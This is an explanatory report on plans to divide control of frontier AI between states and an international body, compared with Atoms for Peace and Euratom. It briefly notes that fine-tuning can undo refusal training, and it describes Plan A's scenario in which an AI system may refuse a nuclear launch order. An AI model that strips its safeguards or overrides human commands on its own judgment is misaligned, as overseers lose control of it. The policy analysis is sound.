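# Splitting frontier AI between national and international control

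## What can be kept national and what can be pooled

Several plans would split control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models, between individual states and an international body. States would keep one part of the work, usually defence and intelligence uses. The international body would run the other, which may be civilian model development or only safety research. The plans borrow from Atoms for Peace and Euratom, two 1950s arrangements that separated civil from military nuclear activity.

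A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can write software, translate a letter and answer a chemistry question, which makes it dual-use, meaning usable for both civil and military purposes. A retained function is an activity that a state keeps under its own control. A pooled function is one that several states finance and govern together through a common body, which is called a civil pool if its rules confine it to non-military purposes.

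### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection between them. To set the weights, developers collect an enormous body of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and run a program that shows the network one example after another. With text, the network usually has to predict the next word. When the prediction is wrong, the program adjusts the weights slightly to make similar predictions more accurate. This stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on.

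Pretraining produces a model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any particular task. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller body of data to change what it does. They may give it examples from one field, such as radiological images, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Fine-tuning takes far less data than pretraining and costs much less. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper on how states interpret each other's AI programmes, argues that whoever holds a model pretrained for civil purposes may be able to convert it cheaply to military use.

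Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests. This refusal training changes the model's weights, and later fine-tuning can undo it. Other safeguards include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and checks on account holders. These are usually separate software on the provider's computers, so a person who copies only the weights does not get them.

Most users of a leading model send requests to a data centre where the provider runs it, and never handle the weights themselves. The provider can log a request, block it or close the user's account. Some developers publish their weights instead. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer can't monitor what they do with it.

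Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, but the resulting weights fit in a file. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly the number of weights). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection at full speed would transfer in about 21 minutes. When Willison wrote, seven providers were already offering the model through one online marketplace.

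Kimi K3 was also close to the frontier at the time. Its developer, Moonshot AI, reports in *Kimi K3* that the model scored 93.5 on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 from the US developer Anthropic and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed Fable 5 by almost ten points on a broader exam taken without tools.

Running a model is harder than copying its weights. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* warned that most people could not run the model on a MacBook. This difficulty does little to stop a government, which can buy or rent a data centre.

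A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them. Weights kept private can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. In a letter questioning AI companies about their security, Sen. Banks's office (2026) called weights an especially valuable target for the Chinese Communist Party.

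A state that can access a shared model's answers can gain some of its capability without ever receiving the weights. It can do this through distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to imitate, so it spreads existing capability but does not by itself advance the frontier.

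### Four places to draw the line

Suppose three states, A, B and C, each pay a third of the cost of one frontier model. A and B want it only for civil purposes, while C wants it for both hospital planning and signals intelligence. C's health ministry would use the model to read admission records, match entries that refer to the same patient and predict which wards will fill. C's intelligence agency would use it to read intercepted messages, match those from the same sender and flag changes in the pattern. Much of this is the same work on different documents. Hickey gives the similar examples of a medical diagnosis model that could be used for battlefield triage and a customer support model that could be used for intelligence analysis.

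The states could draw their line **by use**, with rules on who may do what with the model. C's hospitals, for example, would have accounts but its intelligence agency would not. A common body would run the model in its own data centre and watch the requests. Commercial providers already work this way. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found and banned accounts whose activity could have supported biological weapons development. It could do so partly because its models run on a system it oversees. But Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the leading US companies monitor, detect and block misuse in several layers "with mixed success", and that they have to weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

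Checking who a user is can be harder than checking what the user asks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Within hours it disabled both models worldwide, and it restored access gradually after negotiations. A letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) appears to describe the same action, which it calls a licence requirement under export-control law and a significant new application of that law to AI. A common body with three member governments would be able to verify users more easily than a company serving the public worldwide, because it could issue accounts to named institutions.

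C's agency could still send its intercepts through a hospital account, but it would probably not want to, because staff from A and B might then read them. An intelligence agency therefore has a strong reason to ask for its own copy of the weights. Once C holds a copy, A and B have to rely on C's own account of what it does with the model.

A line **by capability** limits what the model can do for anyone. Developers can leave a subject out of the training data or remove a skill from a trained model. A and B might insist on a model that is poor at breaking into computer networks, and the hospitals would lose little. But they could not remove translation or record matching without harming the hospital work. Hickey expects this overlap between military and civilian skills to grow as models become more general, because military strategy draws on long-term planning and strategic awareness, and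 businesses want both. If C holds the weights, it can also try to train a missing skill back in with its own archive of intercepts.

A line **by function** divides the work on models into activities such as training, safety research (the study of how to keep models under control and hard to misuse) and testing. The three states could pool training and leave use to each government. All three would then receive the weights, and C's agency would get its model for a third of the price. They could instead pool only safety research and testing. Each state would then train its own model, C's agency would use C's, and A and B would have no reason to police that use. This avoids the quarrel over a shared model but requires three training runs instead of one.

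Secrecy also complicates pooled testing. Anyone can test a publicly available model and share the results without revealing much, as Hickey notes, but a state that has fine-tuned a model on reconnaissance images may be reluctant to let others see how it performs.

The states could also divide the work **by facility**, assigning some data centres to civil purposes and others to defence and intelligence. A, B and C would build a common centre for the hospital work and open it to inspectors from all three, while C's agency kept a closed centre of its own. Large buildings are easier to watch than software. A big training run uses a lot of power and water and gives off heat, which Hickey thinks satellites and sensors could detect. Satellites and sensors would not show the run's purpose, since the same chips can serve climate modelling or simulations for military planning. Monitoring mechanisms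 in the hardware could help show what is running and who is running it, though Bengio and colleagues caution that they cannot catch every threat and that some need specialised equipment. An inspector could confirm that only hospital work runs in the common centre without learning anything about a copy of the weights in C's closed centre.

States can combine these lines. A, B and C could keep the only copy of the weights in the common centre and serve hospitals from there, so that C could not fine-tune the model privately. The arrangement would depend on the security of one building and on C's willingness to pay for a model that its own agency cannot have.

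### Three tests of a split

Wherever states draw the line between national and international control, it can work only if the two sides can be separated, other states can see whether a member respects the line, and each state gains more by respecting it than by crossing it.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, is the most pessimistic source on separating civil from military AI. It compares AI with earlier objects of arms control and rates nuclear technology as separable, because civil power stations use low-enriched uranium while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but it rates AI as inseparable. That rating covers AI as a whole. Hickey rates how easily an outsider can tell civil from military at each stage of a model's life, giving very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high for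 military hardware. Drones, for instance, need models that work quickly on a small onboard computer, and these differ from the models behind an office assistant. Planning and scientific research have no such constraint, and neither does most of what C's agency wants to do.

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, objects to the dual-use label, arguing that commercial and state systems come from different institutions and are designed differently. In Max's account, companies build for scale and a wide range of inputs, while security establishments build for robustness, secrecy and control. If so, a state might not want the civil model at all for the functions it retains. But Max classifies the systems without measuring how they differ, and accepts that state programmes take over civilian advances through the movement of staff, reverse-engineering and espionage.

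Hickey suggests measuring how much civil progress carries over to military capability. If civil capability rises by *x* per cent and military capability rises by *y* per cent as a result, the measure is the ratio *y*/*x*. A ratio near 1 means that the two kinds of capability are hard to tell apart. In July 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, because militaries had hardly begun to use such models and the models were not reliable enough for many military settings. Both reasons can weaken with time, so a line between civil and military AI that passes this test in one year may fail it a few years later.

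Separation also affects what other states can see. Hickey borrows a scheme from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who sort dual-use technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily others can tell civil from military use. Integration is how widely a state has built the technology into both its economy and its armed forces. A technology with low distinguishability and high integration is the hardest to monitor, since inspectors must look closely at many places and will see military secrets when they do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) pairs this scheme with Andrew Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because inspections reveal more than whether a state complies, which leads states to refuse them. It infers that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

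The inference is weaker for a narrow line than for AI in general, because an inspector of one common data centre has less to look at and fewer secrets to come across. But software is still hard to verify. Under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors counted missiles and read serial numbers, whereas Hickey points out that a state can modify software so easily that an inspector would struggle to confirm which model a piece of military equipment is using. In the example, A and B would have to establish that C's intelligence agency is not running a file that fits on a few disks, and C has good reasons, some of them innocent, to keep them out of the building.

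States also have to be willing to accept the costs of verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that they were less willing to do so for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was then a fairly low priority, but expected the difference to shrink if the risks became more pressing.

The test of incentives matters because no outside authority can force a state to comply. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make claims that others can check, notes that states generally rely on reciprocity to enforce arms control: each one complies because the others would respond if it did not. A simple sum shows what this requires. Let *G* be what C gains by running a secret copy for its intelligence agency, *p* the chance that A and B find out, and *L* what C loses if they do, such as its access to the next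 shared model. Leaving aside trust and reputation, C does better by respecting the line when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

If the secret copy is worth 100 million dollars to C (*G*) and exclusion would cost it 400 million (*L*), the chance of discovery (*p*) has to exceed one in four to deter C. Better inspection raises *p*. A model that is hard to convert lowers *G*, because C's agency would gain less from the copy. *L* depends on whether A and B would really exclude C, since they would then have to pay C's third of the cost of the next model themselves.

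## The main plans and where each draws the line

Published plans are often less clear than States A, B and C about which function to keep separate. Some writers would leave military uses to a coalition and offer other countries the civil benefits. Others would limit the computing power a state may use to train a model, whatever the model is for, but set no rule on how members' armed forces may use the shared model.

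### Offers modelled on Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace with a speech to the United Nations in 1953. The United States then offered other countries help with civil nuclear technology while enlarging its own arsenal. In 2024, several writers applied similar thinking to AI.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would also offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries that supported its strategy, and Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace.

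Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested two tiers of countries in *Situational Awareness*. A close alliance of democracies would build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) together, much as Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to do with the atomic bomb. Other countries would get the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on dual-use applications.

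Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* is more about regulation than development. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and use export controls to stop other countries from undercutting them.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both leave military use with the coalition. Countries outside it would receive civil products but not finance or govern the work, so they would be more like customers than members of a civil pool. Aschenbrenner's inner alliance is a pool, but partly for military purposes.

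*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, includes the idea of an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. A cartel is usually a group of suppliers that agree on what to sell and to whom, so its members would have to tell the two kinds of application apart before they sold anything. Two of the contributors, Vaynman and Volpe, have a scheme that sorts dual-use technologies partly by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses.

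### One developer for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a much larger pool. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most kinds of work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such development everywhere else. It would work from one highly secure site in a neutral country, possibly Singapore, or from a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

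The ban would apply to training runs above a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The total roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which was already low in 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives a figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, 20 times the limit.

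Computation is a convenient dividing line because it depends on chips, which inspectors can count. Cloud providers already track the size of the jobs they run, so governments could order them to refuse the largest. Few companies make the necessary equipment. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the link between computation and capability may weaken as developers find more efficient methods, and would lower the limit over time.

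But a limit on computation separates large models from small ones, and armed forces can use both. A state could presumably still train a small model to steer drones, because the ban does not cover narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection. It could not train a very large model for military planning, since the proposal has no exemption for defence. If C joined MAGIC, its intelligence agency would lose the right to build a frontier model and would depend on what the consortium chose to release.

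MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for scientific research, extending the work of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. It would check each result for safety and then share it with every member, at little extra cost. General-purpose systems would come later, and only if the consortium judged them safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that member states may deploy these systems and would then have to share the profits fairly. They do not say whether a defence ministry could use them. The ministry would probably not get the weights, because MAGIC would vet its own research before showing it to outside researchers, even those from member countries.

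*Taking control* (Miotti 2025) restates the plan and was evidently written for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Miotti calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, although CERN publishes its results and MAGIC would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. This version sets two thresholds. Only MAGIC could develop models above the higher one, while other developers could build models between the two under the supervision of MAGIC or a regulator it had certified. If the supervision covered governments as well as companies, an intelligence agency training a model in this middle range would have to let an outside regulator in.

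Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether states would accept the ban. A defence exemption might make them more willing, but it would also undermine MAGIC, because a government could call any large training run a defence project.

### A common developer with weighted votes

A plan by the philosopher William MacAskill would leave states more freedom. His paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, named after the consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and would own the resulting models. MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress and attaches a draft treaty in plain English.

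The treaty would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other governments and very large companies could join later by buying equity. MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse to accept that. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

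Votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders | 15% between them | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | In proportion to equity, though the draft lists influence over decisions only among members' benefits |
| Later members, buying in stages | 23% | Governments only |

With 52 per cent of the shares, the United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and which company gets the contract, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, almost exactly what the other eight founders hold together. The other shareholders could never outvote the United States, since they would have at most 48 per cent of the votes.

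In the body of the note, MacAskill also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The draft treaty omits this condition, so the United States could carry a major vote with the support of later members holding 15 per cent, even if all the other founders objected. Companies' shares carry no votes, which could strengthen its position further. If companies held 22 per cent of the equity and only the remaining 78 per cent counted, the United States' 52 per cent would give it exactly two-thirds of the vote by itself.

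Members could train their own models freely up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Above that level, they would need the organisation's approval and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not automate much of AI research and development, since such automation might speed up the creation of still more capable models. The organisation could change the limit as methods improved. The draft treaty is less strict than Forethought's summary of the plan, in which members ban all frontier training outside the project.

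The treaty therefore draws its line by computation and capability. C's agency could train a model on its intercepts with 10²⁶ FLOP without approval. It would need approval for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, but it would not have to show that the model was for civilian use. The rule on AI research might still cover some military models, because a model that can write software well enough to break into foreign networks may also be good at the programming that AI research requires.

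The draft treaty has no clause on members' use of the common model for defence. Countries in good standing (those that stay within the training limit and do not attack members) would receive a commitment that AI will not be used to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its own soil. That seems to forbid using AI to plan an invasion but permit using it to defend against one. The implications for C's signals intelligence are less clear, because lawyers disagree about when espionage violates sovereignty.

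The treaty also requires models that nobody can realistically alter into unsafe ones. A member government that adapted a model for its own army would not obviously break this rule, because MacAskill defines a safe model as one that developers have tested to minimise the risk of losing control of it and that cannot help rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The government might be more likely to break another rule, under which the model's instructions should prevent it from being loyal to any single country.

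If the Pentagon asked to use the common model, the votes required would depend on how the organisation classed the request. It would need a two-thirds majority if classed as a decision to deploy a model, but only the votes of the United States if classed as ordinary business with a customer. MacAskill would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders so that the United States could not take the model on its own, but this would not determine what a member may do with authorised access.

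### A partnership of the United States and its allies

Belfield describes four institutions that governments could build in turn. The first is domestic regulation of frontier AI. The second is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear technology. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The fourth is a joint project to train frontier models, led by the United States with its allies and private companies.

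The agency and the chips agreement are modelled on nuclear institutions. IAEA inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons, whereas the AI agency would verify that each state regulates frontier training properly. States without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield's domestic rules, which aim to prevent unsafe, insecure or secret training, would require AI companies to tell the government about a large training run in advance, report on their security and data centres, and share the results of safety tests. A company could follow all of these rules while building a model for its own country's defence ministry.

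The joint project would bring frontier training together at facilities with extensive security controls. Belfield argues for it partly because of cost. If the trends of 2024 continued, a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and draw five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. It would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which only the richest companies and states could afford. Belfield also argues that an allied project could be more legitimate, more secure and more peaceful than one run by a large technology company or a single state. But a project could be more peaceful than those alternatives and still allow military use, so this claim alone does not establish what a partner's armed forces could do with the model.

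The project would grow in five phases:

1. The partners agree on a pilot project.
2. They carry it out.
3. They increase investment gradually, using what they learned from the pilot.
4. They fold in the remaining projects.
5. They make agreements with adversaries.

For most of this sequence, the line would run between the allies and everyone else. A rival government would see a frontier model controlled by states that already plan their defence together. Even if the partners adopted a civil-only rule, the rival could not help check that they were following it before the fifth phase.

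This also separates the partnership from Intelsat for AGI, which would admit rivals as voting members early on if they bought equity and accepted the rules. Both plans give the United States the leading role and use access to chips to attract members. MacAskill specifies much more about who would decide a disputed case.

### Plans that leave development with companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees no need for a common developer. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes private companies that build AGI under the laws of their host country and sell shares to investors around the world, including governments. States that invest would share in the profits. They would not have to negotiate a split between civil and military use, because the host country's law would continue to govern both. This suits the host, whose armed forces could buy access or use existing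 legal powers to obtain it, while foreign shareholders would have no comparable power.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, also keeps several companies in competition. It is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in *AI 2040* as the least bad plan they knew of, and stressed that they were recommending it, not predicting it.

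Existing companies, such as OpenAI and Alibaba, would go on training models and selling them for business use. They would have to work in licensed data centres that both governments could audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the plan. The two governments would set a ceiling on capability and raise it together, and the resulting models would be available to everyone in the world. Other countries would follow the same rules in exchange for benefits such as data centres on their territory, but would have little say.

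Under Plan A, states would mainly share knowledge of how developers make models. As a first approximation, anyone could see whatever one AI researcher can see, and run any experiment that one researcher could run, including fine-tuning (Cotra, *Total research transparency would be nice*, 2026). But data centres that serve customers would stay private, according to Kokotajlo's interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

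Plan A therefore separates making a model from using it. C's intelligence agency could presumably use the same models as everybody else, and do so in private. Making its own classified model would be much harder. If the agency fine-tuned a model on its intercepts, the transparency rule would let others see the training method and repeat the experiment, which would make it hard to keep the intercepts secret. Exempting classified training would solve the agency's problem but create a data centre that the other side could not audit.

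Astral Codex Ten's summary treats military AI mainly as something a cheating government might build. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. To be cautious, it assumes that a government hides the other 1.5 per cent and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that this would take more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage, so the two countries would need to achieve what they wanted from the deal before then. If the deal collapsed, each country could also destroy computing power that the other had added under it, for example through remote kill switches.

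The scenario ends with a much larger change to defence. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that AI systems reliably act as people intend, governments give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make day-to-day policy, but an AI system could refuse a launch order that lacked good reason. Command of nuclear weapons is about as clear an example as any of a power that states keep for themselves, yet in this scenario neither the state nor an international body would fully control it.

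Plan A has much less detail on how the two governments would settle disputes before then. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan contains no procedures for making decisions. In reply, one of the plan's authors accepted that nations would have to handle matters case by case, but argued that transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would still be a large improvement. For example, the United States and China would have to bargain over a request to exempt a classified military project.

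### The plans compared

The table sets out where each plan places defence. An entry of "no rule" means that the proposal neither permits nor forbids the use.

| Plan | What states pool | What stays national | Use of the result for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Benefits of AI, offered to countries that support the coalition | Military use, within the coalition | Coalition members |
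| Aschenbrenner's two tiers | Development, within a close alliance; peaceful benefits go to other countries | Other countries keep civil AI, with limits on dual-use applications | The alliance, with a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that accept the offer |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | All development above 10²⁴ FLOP | Smaller and narrow models, for any purpose | No rule, and no defence exemption from the ban on training |
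| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | AGI development, ownership of the models and profits | Training up to 10²⁷ FLOP; larger runs with approval, if the model cannot automate much AI research | No rule for members, apart from a commitment not to violate sovereignty |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Frontier training by the United States, its allies and companies | Regulation of companies, certified by an international agency | Described as more peaceful than company or single-state projects, which does not make it civil-only |
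| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Investment and profits | Regulation, by the host country | Depends on the host country's law |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Research findings, audits of data centres and a common ceiling on capability | Companies' development and private use by customers | Models are available to everyone, but transparency leaves little room for classified training |

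## How Atoms for Peace and Euratom separated civil from military uses

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to a few per cent for most power stations and to around 90 per cent for weapons. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which reprocessing plants can separate from the used fuel. Enriched uranium and plutonium are fissile materials, and either can go into a reactor or a bomb.

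After the Second World War, governments considered handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international body. When the plan failed, they kept their weapons and shared some of the civil work.

### Safe and dangerous work in the plan of 1946

In March 1946 the US State Department released a plan for the international control of atomic energy, soon known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Dean Acheson chaired the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal led the consultants who wrote it, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out all dangerous activities and leave safe ones open to governments and private institutions.

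An activity counted as dangerous if it could help solve any of the main problems in making a bomb: obtaining raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning either into a weapon. Uranium mining met this test, even though a mine is many steps from a bomb, and any plant that could make bomb material after small changes also met it. A safe activity could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators intended, and needed little supervision.

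The consultants sorted the field as follows. Denatured fuel, in their sense, contained something that made it hard to use in a bomb.

| Dangerous: for the Authority only | Safe: open to nations and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers for science, medicine and industry |
| Enrichment of uranium | Small, low-power research reactors with denatured fuel |
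| Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that separate it | Large power reactors with denatured fuel, under some supervision |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | |

Power reactors were a borderline case. To make bombs from the fuel, a government would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturing material, and build weapons plants. The consultants estimated that this might take two or three years and yield a small number of weapons. Other governments would have that long to notice and react.

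Safe reactors would still depend on dangerous plants for their fuel. The reactors that made this fuel would also generate power, and the consultants expected about one kilowatt from them for every kilowatt from a safe reactor. The Authority would therefore own about half of all atomic power. The consultants did not want the Authority to run everything, because a total monopoly would disrupt American industry, cause resentment and risk cutting the Authority's staff off from outside experts.

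Unlike Atoms for Peace and Euratom, most plans for splitting AI would put the international body in charge of the dangerous work. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have taken over research on atomic explosives and left hospitals free to use tracers. A civil pool for AI would do the reverse, serving hospitals and leaving weapons to governments. MAGIC is closer to the 1946 plan, because it would take the largest training runs away from every state and leave narrow systems alone.

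A shared frontier model would fail the 1946 test, because State C's intelligence agency could use weights supplied to C's hospitals. By the consultants' reasoning, the weights would have to stay with the international body. C could keep only models too narrow or too weak to be much use to its intelligence agency.

The consultants warned that their line "will not stay fixed" as technology changes, and that nobody should trust an agency unable to re-examine it. The United States took a revised version of the plan to the United Nations later in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

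### Civil assistance while weapons stayed national

By December 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested atomic weapons. In his *Atoms for Peace* speech (1953), Eisenhower acknowledged that the American monopoly had ended and that knowledge of how to build the weapons would probably spread further. He proposed that the governments most involved contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would store and protect the material and allocate it for use in agriculture, medicine and electricity generation.

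Eisenhower expected the first contributions to the bank of fissile material to be small. He thought the plan could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that a worldwide inspection system would cause. He also hoped it would begin to reduce the destructive power of the stockpiles, but he did not ask governments to stop making weapons. In the same speech, he said the American stockpile was growing daily. A government could contribute to the bank and still enlarge its arsenal if it produced more fissile material than it gave away.

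Governments agreed the IAEA's Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. It kept Eisenhower's voluntary principle. Members may offer the agency as much fissile material as they think advisable, and may go on storing it themselves. Once they have offered it, the agency's board decides how to use it, and they cannot reserve it for a particular project. The agency must also spread out the material in its own stores so that no country or region holds a large concentration.

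A member that wants help with a civil project applies to the board, which considers whether the project is useful and feasible. The member must promise not to use the assistance to further any military purpose, and must accept inspection of the project. The promise covers only what the agency supplies or supervises, unless a state asks for wider inspection. Under the Statute alone, a government could therefore run an inspected research reactor with the agency's help and a secret weapons plant with its own money.

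The countries with the most advanced nuclear technology also have a strong position in running the agency. Its Statute reserves ten board seats for them and gives further seats to the leading country in any region the ten do not cover. The main suppliers could therefore oversee other countries' civil projects while keeping their own weapons work outside the agency.

Amodei's offer to countries outside his coalition is much the same. If the coalition supplied a model on the Statute's terms, a recipient would promise not to use that model for military purposes but could still build its own military model. Aschenbrenner would ask more of his second tier of countries, which would have to give up their own superintelligence projects.

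### Common ownership in Euratom

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, went further than Atoms for Peace in pooling civil nuclear work. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed its treaty in March 1957. France was already working towards a bomb, which it tested in 1960, so the treaty had to create a common nuclear market without preventing a member from building nuclear weapons.

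Article 52 of the Euratom Treaty set up a Supply Agency to give all users equal access to ores and fissile materials. The agency has the first option to buy what members produce and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts with sellers inside or outside the Community. In practice, power companies have long negotiated their own contracts and sent them to the agency to conclude.

The Community also owns the plutonium and enriched uranium that its members produce or import, provided the material is subject to Euratom's safeguards (Article 86). These safeguards are the accounting and inspections that check whether material stays in its declared use. Whoever has properly acquired the material keeps an unlimited right to use and consume it (Article 87), so a power company can run its reactor on fuel that the Community owns. If the company breaks the safeguards rules, the European Commission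 can take the material away.

Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that users do not divert materials from their declared uses, which need not be peaceful. A company breaks the rule if it declares a civil use and sends plutonium to a weapons plant, but a defence ministry can declare a military use from the start without breaking it.

Under Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty, safeguards apply to nuclear material whatever its intended use, until it is specially processed for defence needs. They may not cover the material once that processing has begun, or once the processed material is in a military establishment under an operational plan. Community ownership ends when safeguards end, so a kilogram of plutonium could start as Community property under inspection and become national property that Euratom inspectors may not see.

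A shared AI model could come with similar terms. The common body would own the weights and inspect their use until a defence ministry began to adapt them, after which the ministry's version would be under national control. This would let C join without giving up its intelligence agency's model. A and B would get no assurance about what that agency did, even though they had helped to pay for its model.

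### The Court of Justice and the Greenwich reactor

The treaty's defence exemption concerns safeguards, but Euratom also has rules on health and radioactive waste. In April 2005, the European Court of Justice settled a dispute over whether those rules applied to military sites (*Commission v United Kingdom*, C-61/03).

The case concerned Jason, a small reactor that the navy had used for training and research at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. When Britain dismantled it, the Commission complained that Britain had not supplied information about its plans for disposing of the radioactive waste. Article 37 requires members to provide this information so that the Commission can assess the risk of contamination in other member states. Britain replied that the treaty did not apply to military uses of nuclear energy.

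The court agreed with Britain that military activities fall outside the Euratom treaty altogether. It reasoned that the treaty gives the Commission extensive powers, that applying them to military installations could harm a member's essential defence interests, and that the treaty contains no general procedure for protecting those interests. The Commission's opposing argument was plausible, since Article 84 exempts certain defence materials from safeguards, which would be unnecessary if the whole treaty already excluded military activities.

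Jason was an Argonaut reactor, a design that British universities also used for civil research. The machinery and the waste were much the same, so the legal distinction rested on Jason's military purpose. The court added that the Community could still protect people and the environment from military nuclear risks under its general treaty.

Drafters of an AI agreement could face the same problem. If the agreement exempted defence uses from inspection and was otherwise vague, a court might read it as excluding military models entirely. C's agency could then escape the rules on safety testing and on protecting the weights from theft, even though a stolen military copy might be just as dangerous to A and B as a stolen civil one. A clause listing the safety duties that still apply to defence models would reduce this risk.

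### Military uses other than weapons

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, separated permitted from prohibited uses differently. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire nuclear explosives, but they may use nuclear energy for other military purposes, such as powering a submarine. They must also accept IAEA inspection of nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, whether or not the agency supplied it.

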